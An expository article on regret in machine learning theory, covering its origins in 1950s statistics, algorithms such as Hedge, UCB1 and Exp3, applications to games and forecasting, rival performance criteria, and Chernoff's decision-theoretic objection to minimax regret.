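# Regret in theoretical machine learning and its influence on AI safety research

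## What regret measures and where the idea came from

In machine learning theory, regret is the gap between the total payoff a reference strategy would have earned on a problem and the total payoff a learning algorithm earned on it. Researchers use it when an algorithm has to act while it is still learning, so that early mistakes lower its total payoff, as when it chooses which advertisement to show or which treatment to give the next patient. Statisticians and game theorists developed the idea in the 1950s. Computer scientists later made it the usual measure of success in online learning and in much of reinforcement learning theory, and from there it spread to theoretical work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

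Blum and Mansour motivate regret with an example in *Learning, Regret Minimization, and Equilibria*. A designer sells a client a sophisticated algorithm, which runs for a while and loses some money. The designer would like to avoid the embarrassment of the client coming back to complain that a much simpler policy would have lost far less. Regret measures how much more the algorithm lost than the simpler policy would have.

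### The online protocol

Most of the theory starts from the online protocol, which repeats in rounds. In each round, the learner picks an action from a fixed list, observes something about how the actions did, and receives a payoff or loss. Under full feedback, the learner sees what every action on the list would have earned that round, much as an investor can look up the price of shares they didn't buy. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the payoff of the action it took, like a driver who takes one road to work and never finds out how long the others would have taken that morning.

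Nothing in the protocol fixes where the payoffs come from. They may be random, or an opponent may set them each round, knowing the probabilities with which the learner will choose but not how the draw will fall. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, point out that without a probabilistic model there is no expected loss to compute, and so no obvious baseline for judging a forecaster. Theorists therefore supply a baseline of their own, the comparator, which is a reference strategy or a class of them. The most common class consists of the strategies that take the same action in every round. Regret against the best of these is external regret:

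External regret after T rounds = max over actions a of Σ rₜ(a) − Σ rₜ(aₜ)

Here rₜ(a) is the payoff of action a in round t, aₜ is the action the learner took, and both sums run over rounds 1 to T. Blum and Mansour use losses instead of payoffs and reverse the order of subtraction, which gives the same number. The first sum uses the recorded payoffs, assuming they would have been the same if the learner had acted differently.

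Other comparators change some of the learner's choices instead of replacing them all. Blum and Mansour give the example of an investor who is told that "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". Internal regret is how much worse the learner did than it would have done with the best single swap of this kind. It matters mostly in game theory, and most of what follows uses external regret.

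Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Regret divided by T then goes to zero, so the learner's average payoff per round catches up with the comparator's. For example, if regret grows like the square root of T, it is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, or 0.01 per round and then 0.001. This is usually called the "no-regret property", as in Cesa-Bianchi and Orabona's *Online Learning Algorithms*. The name is slightly misleading because total regret can keep growing forever even though the average goes to zero.

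An online learning algorithm takes its data one item at a time, but it can aim for low expected loss rather than low regret. For this reason, *Low-Regret Learning*, a reading list begun in 2012, objects to "on-line learning" as a name for the field.

### Guessing red or blue

A small game shows how much depends on the comparator. In each of ten rounds the learner guesses red or blue, sees the right answer, and scores a point if the guess was correct. Red comes up six times and blue four, and the learner gets five right. A player who had said red every time would have scored six, so the learner's external regret is 1. A player who knew the whole sequence would have scored ten, and against that player the regret is 5. (Regret can also be negative. A learner who got eight right would have a regret of −2 against the best fixed colour.)

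Only the first of these targets can be achieved if the sequence can be anything. In Blum and Mansour's proof, an opponent looks at the learner's probabilities each round and makes the less likely guess the right one. The learner then scores at most half a point a round in expectation, while the player who knows the sequence scores a full point. The expected regret is at least 5 after ten rounds and at least 500 after a thousand, and the average per round never falls below one half. With N actions instead of two colours, the opponent can force a regret of T(1 − 1/N) over T rounds.

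Blum and Mansour show that a learner with full feedback and payoffs between 0 and 1 can keep its expected regret against the best fixed action to at most 2√(T ln N) on every sequence of T rounds with N actions. It does this by shifting weight away from actions that have done badly, a method closely related to the Hedge algorithm. For two colours, the bound is about 17 over 100 rounds and 167 over 10,000. Over ten rounds it is 5.3, which is too large to be much use, so the guarantee matters mainly for long runs.

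It also requires the learner to randomise. If the learner follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule can make every guess wrong. One of the two colours comes up in at least half the rounds, so the regret against it is at least T/2.

An example from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi helps explain why restricting the comparator makes such a difference. Suppose a forecaster hears the predictions of N experts each round and knows that one of them will never make a mistake, but not which one. The forecaster follows the majority of the experts who have been right in every round so far. Whenever the forecast is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts were wrong too, and they drop out. The forecaster therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, however long the run, so with 1,000 experts the limit is nine. Now suppose the experts are all 1,024 possible sequences of red and blue over ten rounds.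 One is certain to be right throughout, but the bound is log₂ 1,024 = 10 mistakes in ten rounds, which guarantees nothing. When the comparators include every possible sequence, the forecaster can't rule out enough of them before the rounds end.

No method of guessing can guarantee a regret much below the square root of T. Cesa-Bianchi and Orabona prove this in a more general setting with random signs, and the colour game shows the idea. If a fair coin chooses the colours, every method gets half of them right on average, but always guessing whichever colour turns out to be more common does better. Over ten rounds the more common colour comes up 6.2 times on average, so every learner has an expected regret of about 1.2. Over 10,000 rounds the expected regret is about 40. The learner who got five right out of ten, with a regret of 1, did about as well as anyone could expect to against a coin.

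That last case also shows that low regret doesn't always mean good prediction. Recht (2026) uses the same game in *Should Have Known Better*, a set of notes for a graduate seminar. The real player can do anything but lacks information, while the imaginary player has the information but may use only a few strategies. If red and blue come up equally often, random guessing matches the imaginary player on average, even though nobody has predicted anything. Recht complains that such comparisons are often with "something that you probably don't actually care about". This complaint is fair and applies to any regret bound, which is informative only to the extent that the comparator is worth matching.

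### Slot machines, priors and states

Recht finds regret far more natural in the stochastic bandit problem, where a player has two slot machines with fixed but unknown average payouts and sees only the payout of the machine just played. In expectation, no strategy beats always playing the better machine, so the comparator is what an informed player would do. Some regret is unavoidable because the player has to try both machines to learn which is better. If the player always chose the worse machine, regret would grow in proportion to the number of pulls. Bandit algorithms aim for slower, sublinear growth. Medical trials have the same structure, since every patient who gets the inferior treatment adds to the regret, and so does the chance of settling on the wrong treatment at the end.

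Bayesian regret is regret averaged over a prior, a probability distribution on the environments the learner might be in. Suppose one slot machine pays a dollar 60% of the time and another 40%, with even odds on which is which. A player who always pulls the left lever has no regret in one of these environments and an expected regret of 20 cents a pull in the other. The Bayesian regret is therefore 10 cents a pull, and the worst-case regret is 20 cents. The gap can be much larger with a more lopsided prior, so a learner can have low Bayesian regret but very high regret in an environment that the prior makes unlikely.

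The player's choices do not change the slot machines, but in a Markov decision process (MDP), an action can affect what the learner can do and earn later. An MDP has a state, such as the position of a robot or the stock in a warehouse. The state and the action together determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. The comparator is usually a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. MDPs are the standard model in reinforcement learning. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi noted in 2006 that their own framework lacked states, and that this had so far prevented a single theory covering both prediction and sequential decisions.

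### Origins, 1950 to 1957

Regret entered statistics through a disagreement about how pessimistic a decision rule should be. Abraham Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treated statistics as something like a game against nature: the statistician chooses a rule for turning data into decisions, and nature chooses the true state of the world. A cautious statistician can pick the rule whose expected loss in the worst state is smallest, but that choice depends on how loss is defined. In a drought every crop does badly, so if loss means money lost, the drought dominates the calculation even though no choice of crop could have prevented it. Leonard Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) proposed measuring loss relative to the best act for the true state. By this measure, a farmer who loses 80 in a drought when the best crop would have lost 75 has a loss of 5. The minimax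 regret rule chooses the act whose largest shortfall is smallest. Savage's proposal concerned a single decision, and Herbert Robbins introduced learning from repeated ones.

A National Academy of Sciences memoir of Robbins (2024) lists compound decisions and bandit problems among three major innovations he made between 1951 and 1956. A compound decision problem consists of many independent problems of the same form. In Robbins's 1951 example, each problem has a hidden number, either −1 or +1, and the statistician has to guess it from an observation with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. For a single problem, the cautious answer is to go by the sign of the observation, which is wrong about 16% of the time. With many problems, the statistician can use the average of all the observations to estimate how many of the hidden numbers are +1. If only one in ten is, guessing +1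 only when an observation exceeds about 1.1 reduces the error rate to 7%.

Hannan and Robbins (1955) recount in *Asymptotic Solutions of the Compound Decision Problem for Two Completely Specified Distributions* that the 1951 example gave a procedure that performs uniformly close to the best "simple" rule when there are enough problems. A simple rule treats every problem alike and uses only that problem's own data. The best one depends on the share of +1s, which the statistician does not know beforehand. The best simple rule is very nearly the modern comparator, a single fixed rule picked with hindsight. The difference is that Robbins's statistician has all the data before deciding anything.

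In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) studied the case where data arrive one at a time and the experimenter's choices determine which data arrive. In his example, a player has two coins of unknown bias and n tosses, and gets a dollar for each head. The only goal is to win as much money as possible. Someone who knew which coin was better would toss only that one, and Robbins measured how far the player falls short of this as the loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs". This loss multiplied by the number of tosses is what bandit theorists now call expected regret.

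Robbins first tried keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail. If the coins come up heads with probabilities α and β, this rule earns (α + β − 2αβ)/(2 − α − β) per toss in the long run. It does worst when one coin never comes up heads and the other does 58.6% of the time. It then earns 41.4 cents a toss, while a player who knew which coin was better would earn 58.6, a loss of 17.2 cents. The rule improves on picking a coin at random and sticking with it, which can lose 50 cents a toss on average, but its regret still grows linearly with the number of tosses.

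The paper's second rule eliminates it. Robbins set aside two fixed lists of toss numbers that become ever rarer, one for each coin. For example, the first coin's list could be the perfect squares and the second coin's the numbers just after them. The player must use the assigned coin on those tosses and the coin with the better average so far on all others. The compulsory tosses make up about 2% of the first 10,000, and their share keeps shrinking. But they never stop, so by the law of large numbers both averages converge to their true values, and the loss per toss goes to zero for every pair of coins. Robbins gave no rate for this convergence, and the paper left open how small a player could make the largest possible loss over a given number of tosses.

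The argument depends on the coins keeping their biases. David Blackwell and James Hannan, working on repeated games, dropped that condition and let an opponent choose each move. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), Blackwell studied games in which each round's payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number. A set of such lists is approachable if the player has a strategy that brings the average payoff arbitrarily close to the set, with high probability, whatever the opponent does. Lehrer and Solan describe approachability as the analogue of the max-min level in ordinary games, the amount a player can secure against any opponent. Blackwell showed that a convex set is approachable if and only if, for every mixture of moves the opponent might use, the player has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set.

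Regret can be put in this form. In the colour game, the two numbers are how much better "red" and "blue" would have done than the learner's guess in that round. The learner has sublinear regret if the average of each ends up at zero or below. Suppose the learner knew that the opponent would play red with probability 0.6. Guessing red gives expected values of 0 and −0.2, neither above zero, and the learner has such a reply to any other mixture of red and blue. Blackwell's condition therefore holds, so the learner can do as well in the long run without knowing the mixture. Hannan said in an interview that Blackwell saw this use of the theorem only later (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010, *A Conversation with James Hannan*). Blackwell published it in a separate paper.

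Hannan had been a student of Robbins, and before that an army meteorologist who made forecasts by searching old records for days like the present one and predicting whatever had usually followed. When Hannan raised the version of the compound problem in which decisions are made in sequence, Robbins replied that it was harder, since only the earlier data are available at each stage. Hannan's solution, published in 1957, was to play a good reply to the opponent's record so far, with some smoothing. The smoothing is essential. Without it, a learner who always guesses the leading colour, and red when the two are tied, will be wrong every time if the colours alternate starting with blue. The learner first guesses red and blue comes up, then guesses blue because it leads, and red comes up. After ten rounds the learner has scored nothing, while always guessing the same colour would have scored five.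 One way to break the pattern is to add a random amount to each colour's tally before comparing them.

Hannan compared the learner's average loss with that of the best fixed reply to the opponent's whole record, and called the excess "modified regret". Gilliland's thesis extending this work, *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, states Hannan's result that for various finite games the modified regret is of order 1/√n after n rounds, uniformly over the opponent's possible moves. Total regret is therefore of order √n, the same growth as in the bounds Blum and Mansour give for the colour game.

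Hardly anyone outside Hannan's circle noticed his results. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi attribute this partly to cryptic writing and notation. They cite a 1992 method for predicting sequences and a 1993 method for choosing among forecasters as Hannan strategies that went unrecognised. Computer scientists working on online learning rediscovered the results in the 1990s. The phrase "Hannan consistency", which means that a strategy's average regret is at most zero in the limit, may have first appeared in print in 2001.

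## Why theorists adopted regret as their standard

Recht recounts in *Should Have Known Better* that every attempt to explain regret to students prompts the question "Wait, why do we care about that?" The usual teaching materials seldom discuss this question at length. Bubeck's lectures, *Introduction to regret analysis*, present regret as the performance measure in the basic setting, alongside the actions and the number of rounds. In *Online Learning Lecture Notes*, Gaillard (2023) recommends four books and surveys published between 2006 and 2020, all of which build their theory on regret. Slivkins (2019) wrote another textbook, devoted to bandits. Current courses still use these works. Jamieson (2026) acknowledges that *Interactive Machine Learning* overlaps heavily with the newest work on Gaillard's list, by Lattimore and Szepesvári. Elad Hazan's textbook on online convex optimization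 is first on the reading list of a spring 2026 course page titled *Can the mechanism of learning be automated and implemented by a machine?* Another course, *Algorithmic Foundations of Interactive Learning* (2025), covers both regret minimization and the fine-tuning of large language models.

Regret is clearly the standard, but theorists' reasons for choosing it are less well documented. They have to be inferred from what theorists could prove with it and which problems they had in mind.

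### A guarantee for any data

Most statistical guarantees depend on an assumption about where the data come from, usually that each item is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Share prices and road traffic don't behave like that. A regret bound can hold without the assumption, as the bound for the Hedge algorithm does. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced Hedge in the 1990s with the story of a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let more successful friends place the bets, but doesn't know how to divide the money among them.

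Hedge keeps a weight for each of N actions, and every weight starts at 1. In each round t, it picks an action with probability proportional to its weight. It then receives the reward rₜ(a) of every action a, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies that action's weight by e^(η rₜ(a)). The designer sets the learning rate η, a small positive number, beforehand.

The proof follows the sum of the weights, W. Let G be the learner's expected total payoff after T rounds and G* the total payoff of the best single action. That action's weight has grown to e^(ηG*), and the sum can't be smaller than one of its parts:

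W ≥ e^(ηG*)

There is also a ceiling on W. In each round the sum is multiplied by the average of e^(η rₜ(a)) over the actions, taken with the learner's own probabilities. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, limits this average. If a random quantity X lies between 0 and 1 and has mean μ, the mean of e^(ηX) is at most e^(ημ + η²/8). Here μ is the learner's expected payoff in that round. The sum starts at N, so after T rounds:

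W ≤ N e^(ηG + η²T/8)

Putting the two inequalities together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives a bound on the regret:

G* − G ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is the cost of learning slowly, which is high when η is small. The second is the cost of overreacting to lucky streaks, which is high when η is large. The total is smallest when the two are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T), and the bound becomes:

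Regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043 and the regret is at most 107, or about 0.011 per round. At that learning rate, an action 100 points ahead of another has 73 times its weight. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, rising only to 263 with a million actions. A designer who doesn't know T can start by guessing a small number of rounds, then double the guess and restart the algorithm each time the run reaches that length. This multiplies the bound by at most about 3.4.

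The argument requires only that the payoffs lie between 0 and 1, however they arose. This is a strong result, but it isn't quite free of assumptions, because external regret still assumes that the environment doesn't react to the learner. A talk abstract from Microsoft notes that many online learning algorithms allow an opponent to generate the data but assume that the opponent doesn't react, and that researchers knew very little about stronger opponents.

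Preparing for every possible sequence can also lead to more regret than necessary when the data are well behaved. Suppose the payoffs are independent draws, and the best action beats the others by an average of Δ per round. A learner who always picks the action with the highest total so far then has a regret of order (ln N)/Δ, however long the run. The same learner can fail completely against an opponent, as the alternating colours showed, but someone who is confident that the payoffs are independent draws has no reason to accept more regret for protection against one.

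### Bounds that meet

Theorists could also tell how far a regret bound was from the best possible. The coin argument from the colour game works for any number of actions. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the luckiest action finishes on average about 77 points ahead of any learner, so no algorithm can guarantee a regret below about 77. Hedge guarantees a regret of at most about 107. When the number of actions N and the number of rounds T are both large, the lead approaches Hedge's bound of √(T ln N / 2), so no algorithm can improve on that bound in general, even by a constant factor.

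Herbert Robbins helped prove the lower bound for slot machines with fixed average payouts, 33 years after he posed the two-coin problem. Lai and Robbins (1985) considered strategies whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every set of machines. They proved that over a long run, such a strategy must pull a worse machine at least about (ln T)/D times. D is the relative entropy between the payouts of that machine and the best one, which measures how quickly pulls of the worse machine rule out that it is as good as the best. For machines that pay a dollar 40% and 60% of the time, D is 0.081. Over 10,000 pulls, the formula gives 114 pulls of the worse machine, for a regret of about 23 dollars. Lai and Robbins also constructed strategies that achieve this rate in the limit.

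Regret under Robbins's 1952 rule with the perfect squares grows faster than the Lai–Robbins formula. The rule forces about √T pulls of the worse machine in T total pulls, which costs 200 dollars over a million pulls, compared with 34 dollars under the formula.

UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, replaces the forced pulls with a bonus for uncertainty. After trying each machine once, it always pulls the one with the highest value of

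average payout so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of pulls so far and n is how many of them went to that machine. Suppose that after 1,000 pulls one machine has averaged 0.6 over 900 pulls and the other 0.4 over 100. Their scores are 0.72 and 0.77, so UCB1 goes back to the machine that looks worse. Its regret is at most 8(ln T)/Δ plus a small constant for each worse machine, where Δ is the gap in average payout. That comes to about 369 dollars for the two machines over 10,000 pulls. UCB1 therefore has the right growth rate, and its guarantee holds for every T, but the bound is 16 times the Lai–Robbins figure. In 2011 a refinement called KL-UCB brought the leading constant down to the optimal one.

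When an opponent sets the payoffs under bandit feedback, neither UCB1 nor plain Hedge works. Kun's *Adversarial Bandits and the Exp3 Algorithm* (2013) explains the usual solution, Exp3, and credits it to Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire. Exp3 runs Hedge on estimated payoffs. It divides the observed payoff by the probability of choosing that action, and records zero for all the others. If it has a 10% chance of choosing an action with a payoff of 0.8, it records 8 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.8. The estimates are right on average but very noisy, which makes the regret bound larger. The original bound is about 2.63√(TN ln N), or 1,262 for ten actions and 10,000 rounds, compared with 107 under full feedback.

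The lower bound is of order √(TN), which left a gap of a factor of √(ln N) between it and the upper bound. For ten actions that factor is about 1.5, too small to matter to anyone running an advertising system. But closing the gap was a well-defined open problem, and Audibert and Bubeck solved it in 2009. Other researchers started by calculating the smallest regret that any learner could guarantee, often without finding an algorithm that achieved it. In *Relax and Localize*, Rakhlin, Shamir and Sridharan (2012) showed how to turn upper bounds on this value into algorithms, both known and new.

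*Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Luo, 2026) studies n players with d actions each, who all run versions of the same algorithm against one another. The √T lower bound doesn't apply, because no player is trying to maximize another's regret, and total regret can stay below a fixed limit forever. Earlier in 2026, Ha proved such a limit for one version of Hedge with a constant learning rate, and Dagan and colleagues then showed that the limit can be exponential in nd. Luo's version slows down any player who is doing exceptionally well, and achieves a limit of order √n log d. For three players with ten actions each, √n log d is about 4, while the exponent in Dagan and colleagues' result is proportional to nd, which is 30. Soleymani and Piliouras had already reached the same rate with a different algorithm, but Luo notes that the new one has the advantage of running efficiently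 on some games that are too large to write out as a table.

A shared standard such as regret lets researchers build on each other's work, but it can also lead them to overlook good methods. In 1933 William Thompson proposed choosing each treatment with probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the data so far. Chapelle and Li reported in 2011 that the method did very well on simulated data and on data from advertising and news recommendation. Agrawal and Goyal proved a logarithmic regret bound for it only in 2012, so a ranking by proven bounds would have left it out for nearly eighty years.

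### From regret to other results

Freund and Schapire used Hedge to derive AdaBoost, a method for combining many weak classifiers into an accurate one, in the same paper that introduced Hedge. Theorists can also convert regret bounds into several other kinds of result, and Recht (2026) defends this part of the theory in *Arbitrary Geometry*. Recht is "not sure" that adversarial regret (regret against a fixed action when an opponent sets the payoffs) is useful on its own, but such bounds are often easy to prove and imply results that people want.

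The clearest case is prediction on new data. An online learner sees T examples drawn independently from the same distribution. It chooses a predictor before seeing each example, so the example is a fair test of that predictor. The predictors' average expected loss is therefore at most the best fixed predictor's expected loss plus the regret divided by T. Picking one of these predictors at random gives a single predictor with the same guarantee on average. If the loss is convex, averaging the predictors works at least as well. With ten candidate rules and 10,000 examples, Hedge's bound puts the expected loss on new data within 0.011 of the best rule's.

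Theorists call this online-to-batch conversion. It produces a generalization bound, a limit on how much worse a predictor may do on data it hasn't seen. The regret bound holds without assuming that the data are independent, and only the last step needs that assumption. Recht takes the ease of the conversion to suggest that most generalization bounds come more from geometry than from anything mysterious about learning.

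Stochastic gradient descent fits the same pattern. It minimizes a function by taking small steps downhill, using a noisy estimate of the slope from a few examples at a time. Suppose an opponent chooses a new convex function in each of T rounds. If the starting point is at most a distance D from the comparator and no slope is steeper than S, gradient descent with a suitable step size has a regret of at most DS√T. When the functions are instead random samples whose average is the function to be minimized, that function's value at the average of the points visited is, in expectation, within DS/√T of its minimum, so taking four times as many steps halves the error bound.

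Theorists also applied regret analysis to methods for training neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Kingma and Ba gave a regret bound for convex problems when they introduced Adam, a widely used training method, in 2014. In 2018, Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed that the proof was wrong and gave a simple convex problem on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero. People kept using Adam anyway, so although the regret bound helped to present the method, the method's success did not depend on it.

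For games, the conversion needs neither independent data nor convex losses. Suppose Row and Column play a game in which Row tries to maximize a payoff and Column tries to minimize it. Both use learners with an average regret of at most ε, and Row's average payoff is g. No action or mixture of actions would have earned Row more than g + ε against the mixture of actions Column used over the run. Likewise, no action or mixture of Column's would have held Row below g − ε against Row's own mixture. The two players' mixtures therefore form an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone. If both players run Hedge with ten actions for 10,000 rounds, 2ε is about 0.021.

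As the run gets longer, ε goes to zero and the two levels meet. Procaccia, Zhao and de Raaij (2026), in *Minimax Theorem via No-Regret Learning*, use this idea to prove von Neumann's 1928 theorem that every such game has a value. The result holds for averages over the run, but the strategies in individual rounds may keep cycling. With more than two players, or payoffs that don't sum to zero, low regret leads only to a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to a single action beforehand.

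Poker needs one more step because the players can't see each other's cards. *Modern Topics in Games and RL* (Koehler, 2026) explains that theorists group all the situations a player can't tell apart, and that a strategy gives the probability of each action for each group. Counterfactual regret minimization runs a separate small learner for each group. These learners often use regret matching, which plays each action in proportion to how much better it would have done so far. If the regrets for raising, calling and folding are 30, 10 and −5, the learner raises three times in four, calls once in four and never folds. The regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets in the groups, so reducing each of them moves both players towards equilibrium.

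In 2015 Bowling and colleagues used a variant of this method to compute a strategy for two-player limit Texas hold'em so close to an equilibrium that a lifetime of play would not reveal the difference. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, where the equilibrium guarantee doesn't hold. Recht calls the underlying theorem the backbone of modern poker bots, but lets readers decide how much solving poker matters.

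### Good scores without understanding

Regret bounds also have consequences for forecasting, and here Recht is more critical. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 20% of the days for which the forecast was 20%. In the 1990s Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can achieve this without knowing anything about what produces the outcomes. In *Calibrated Games*, Recht (2026) explains how this method extends to many other tests. Each test is a function of the forecast and other information, and the forecaster must keep the average product of the test's value and the forecast error small. A test for calibration at 20%, for instance, equals one whenever the forecast is 20% and zero otherwise. The forecaster chooses each forecast to offset the errors so far, which requires a record of those errors but no knowledge of the weather.

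Recht (2026) concludes in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* that a good prediction score shows only that a forecaster has met the terms of the evaluation, not that the forecaster understands the world.

The criticism is right about calibration, but Recht's own account limits how far it applies. If it rains every other day, a forecast of 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score, which averages the squared errors, is 0.25, while a forecaster who has noticed the pattern gets a perfect 0. Recht grants in *Calibrated Games* that no forecaster can guarantee a low Brier score against an opponent. Bookkeeping can guarantee a good score only relative to a comparator or a list of tests, so knowledge still helps a forecaster get a low score.

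### Small decisions, repeated often

The favourite examples in this literature are problems in which someone makes the same kind of choice many times and cares about the total result, which is what regret measures. Procaccia (2026) introduces no-regret learning with a commuter who picks a route each morning and finds out how long it took, 53 minutes one day and 47 the next. Auer and colleagues motivated their work on Exp3 with the routing of data packets through a network. In web advertising, a poor choice loses one click, and the next visitor arrives a moment later. Li, Chu, Langford and Schapire tested a bandit algorithm on more than 33 million visits to Yahoo's front page in 2010. It used each visitor's characteristics to choose a news story, and got 12.5% more clicks than an algorithm that ignored them.

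Portfolios suit the theory a little less well. If one share doubles and then halves in alternate periods while another does the opposite, an investor who holds either one ends up where they started after every two periods. An investor who puts half the money in each, and restores the even split every period, grows it by 25% per period, or about 87-fold over twenty periods. The best single share is therefore a poor comparator, and in 1991 Thomas Cover proposed a method that competes with the best constantly rebalanced portfolio instead. Investors also need to avoid ruin, since somebody who has lost everything can't recover in later rounds. Hedge's proof rules this out by requiring payoffs between 0 and 1.

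Thompson and Robbins both had medical experiments in mind, where giving a patient the wrong drug may do serious and irreversible harm. The mathematics of regret still works there because one patient's outcome doesn't change the options for the next. Recht (2026), in *You Play to Win the Game*, defines a bandit problem by this feature, as many rounds with no relationship between them. When actions do affect later states, as in a Markov decision process (MDP), regret theory usually also assumes that the environment resets or that the learner can recover from its mistakes. Control engineers, whose systems rarely allow this, tend to ask for stability first.

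Villar, Bowden and Wason wrote in 2015 that clinical trials had become a typical motivating example for bandit theory, but that hardly any of the theory's results had ever been used to design a real trial.

### The rivals

Theorists had several other ways to judge a learner, and all of them are still in use. The closest to regret is the mistake bound. *Online learning* (2022), a lecture from the University of British Columbia, defines it as the largest number of mistakes a learner can make when some hypothesis in its class gives all the right answers. One example is the log₂ N limit for following the majority of the surviving experts. In that case the best expert makes no mistakes, so the learner's regret equals the number of mistakes it makes.

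The difference appears when no expert is perfect. Suppose the best of ten experts is wrong in 3,000 of 10,000 rounds. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm halves an expert's weight after each mistake and follows the weighted vote. Its classic guarantee is at most about 2.41 times the sum of the best expert's mistakes and log₂ N, where N is the number of experts. Here that allows 7,236 mistakes, more than random guessing would make on average. Hedge makes at most 3,107 in expectation. Mistake bounds remain useful in classification theory and in the study of learning from private data, where the quantity that governs them turned out to determine which hypothesis classes can be learned under strict privacy.

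PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, apply to the hypothesis a learner returns after training. With probability at least 1 − δ, that hypothesis has an error rate within ε of the best in its class. If there are ten hypotheses, about 6,100 independent examples are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Because mistakes during training don't count, these guarantees suit a spam filter that a company trains once and then sells, but not a system that serves customers while it learns.

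In reinforcement learning, a PAC guarantee often limits the number of rounds in which the learner falls short by more than ε. Regret measures only the total shortfall, so a learner that loses a full point in each of ten rounds has the same regret as one that loses a hundredth of a point in each of a thousand rounds. The PAC guarantee is more informative when some errors are much worse than others. In 2017, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill introduced a stronger PAC guarantee, with applications such as healthcare in mind, and showed that it also implies a regret bound.

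Best-arm identification is a version of the bandit problem in which earnings during the experiment don't count. The experimenter divides a fixed number of pulls among the machines however they like, then recommends one. Simple regret is the difference between the average payout of the best machine and that of the recommended one. With the machines that pay 60% and 40% of the time, an experimenter who splits 200 pulls evenly picks the wrong one less than 2% of the time. With 1,000 pulls, the risk falls below one in 400 million, but the 500 pulls of the worse machine cost an average of 100 dollars in lost payouts.

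Minimizing ordinary regret conflicts with minimizing simple regret. An algorithm with low ordinary regret soon stops pulling the machine that seems worse, so it gathers little evidence that the machine is worse. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz proved in 2009 that when ordinary regret grows only logarithmically, simple regret can shrink no faster than an inverse power of the number of pulls. Dividing the pulls evenly among the machines makes simple regret shrink exponentially. Simple regret is the better measure for tuning a model's settings or choosing a design in a simulator, where failed trials waste only time.

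A Bayesian goes further and looks for the best possible strategy given a prior. For a long time, computing this strategy looked hopeless. In the 1970s John Gittins found a solution for independent machines when each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. The player calculates an index for each machine from that machine's own record and pulls the machine with the highest index. The index is the sure payment per round that would be just as attractive as trying the machine with the option to switch to that payment at any time. Suppose each round counts for 90% of the previous one, and an untried machine is equally likely to have any payout probability from 0 to 1. Its expected payout is 0.5, but its index is 0.70, because the player can keep playing it if it pays well and leave if it doesn't.

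Now suppose the other machine is known to pay 60% of the time. The player tries the new machine first. If the first pull fails, its index drops to 0.50, and the player switches permanently to the known machine. There is a 16% chance that the abandoned machine was better, in which case total undiscounted regret grows linearly forever. The strategy is still optimal for this prior and discount, because later gains count for too little to justify another try.

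The Bayesian's best strategy therefore does not achieve sublinear regret. The choice between the two criteria depends on whether the distant future matters and whether the player believes the prior. Gittins's method is still a standard tool in scheduling and in the economics of search. It does not give the exact solution if the machines' payouts are related or if switching between them carries a penalty, and it can do badly if the prior is wrong.

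### Which reasons fit the history

The theorems and regret's place in the textbooks are documented, but how much each reason mattered is an inference, for which the order of events is the best evidence. Hannan's 1957 result already made no assumptions about the opponent's moves, yet it was neglected. Such a guarantee was therefore evidently not enough to win over the field, although the paper's cryptic writing may have contributed to the neglect.

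In the 1990s, theorists proved regret bounds that depend on the number of actions only through its logarithm. Hannan and the game theorists had treated that number as a constant. For computer scientists it could be the number of routes through a network or of rules a program might follow, so the new bounds made very large classes of comparators practical. The conversions were plausibly another early reason to adopt regret, since AdaBoost appeared in the same paper as Hedge. Web advertising probably explains much of the later interest in bandits, but it came too late to explain why theorists took up regret, since Hedge and Exp3 both date from 1995. Routing and portfolios were already in the literature when these methods appeared, but papers often mention applications that had little to do with why anyone did the work.

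## Objections from decision theory

Decision theorists object that minimizing regret can conflict with choosing well. Adding an option that nobody takes can change which of the other options has the lowest worst-case regret. When the environment reacts to the agent, a strategy can have no regret while earning about a third of what a simple alternative would have earned.

### How an unwanted option changes the choice

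Minimax regret, the rule Savage proposed in 1951, needs only a table of payoffs and no probabilities. Suppose an agent doesn't know which of two states holds and has these options:

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 9 |

When only A and B are available, the best possible payoff is 10 in state 1 and 5 in state 2. A falls short by 5 at worst and B by 6, so the rule picks A. Adding C raises the best payoff in state 2 to 9. A now falls short by 9 at worst, B still by 6, and C by 10, so the rule picks B. Adding C has made the agent switch from A to B, even though the agent doesn't choose C.

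Herman Chernoff made this objection in *Rational Selection of Decision Functions* (1954). He thought that under any reasonable rule, an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the rest. The failure matters in practice because somebody who wants the agent to pick B can arrange it by adding C to the list. It also affects the choice of learning algorithms. If A, B and C are policies and the states are environments, adding a policy to the comparator class can reverse the ranking of two others.

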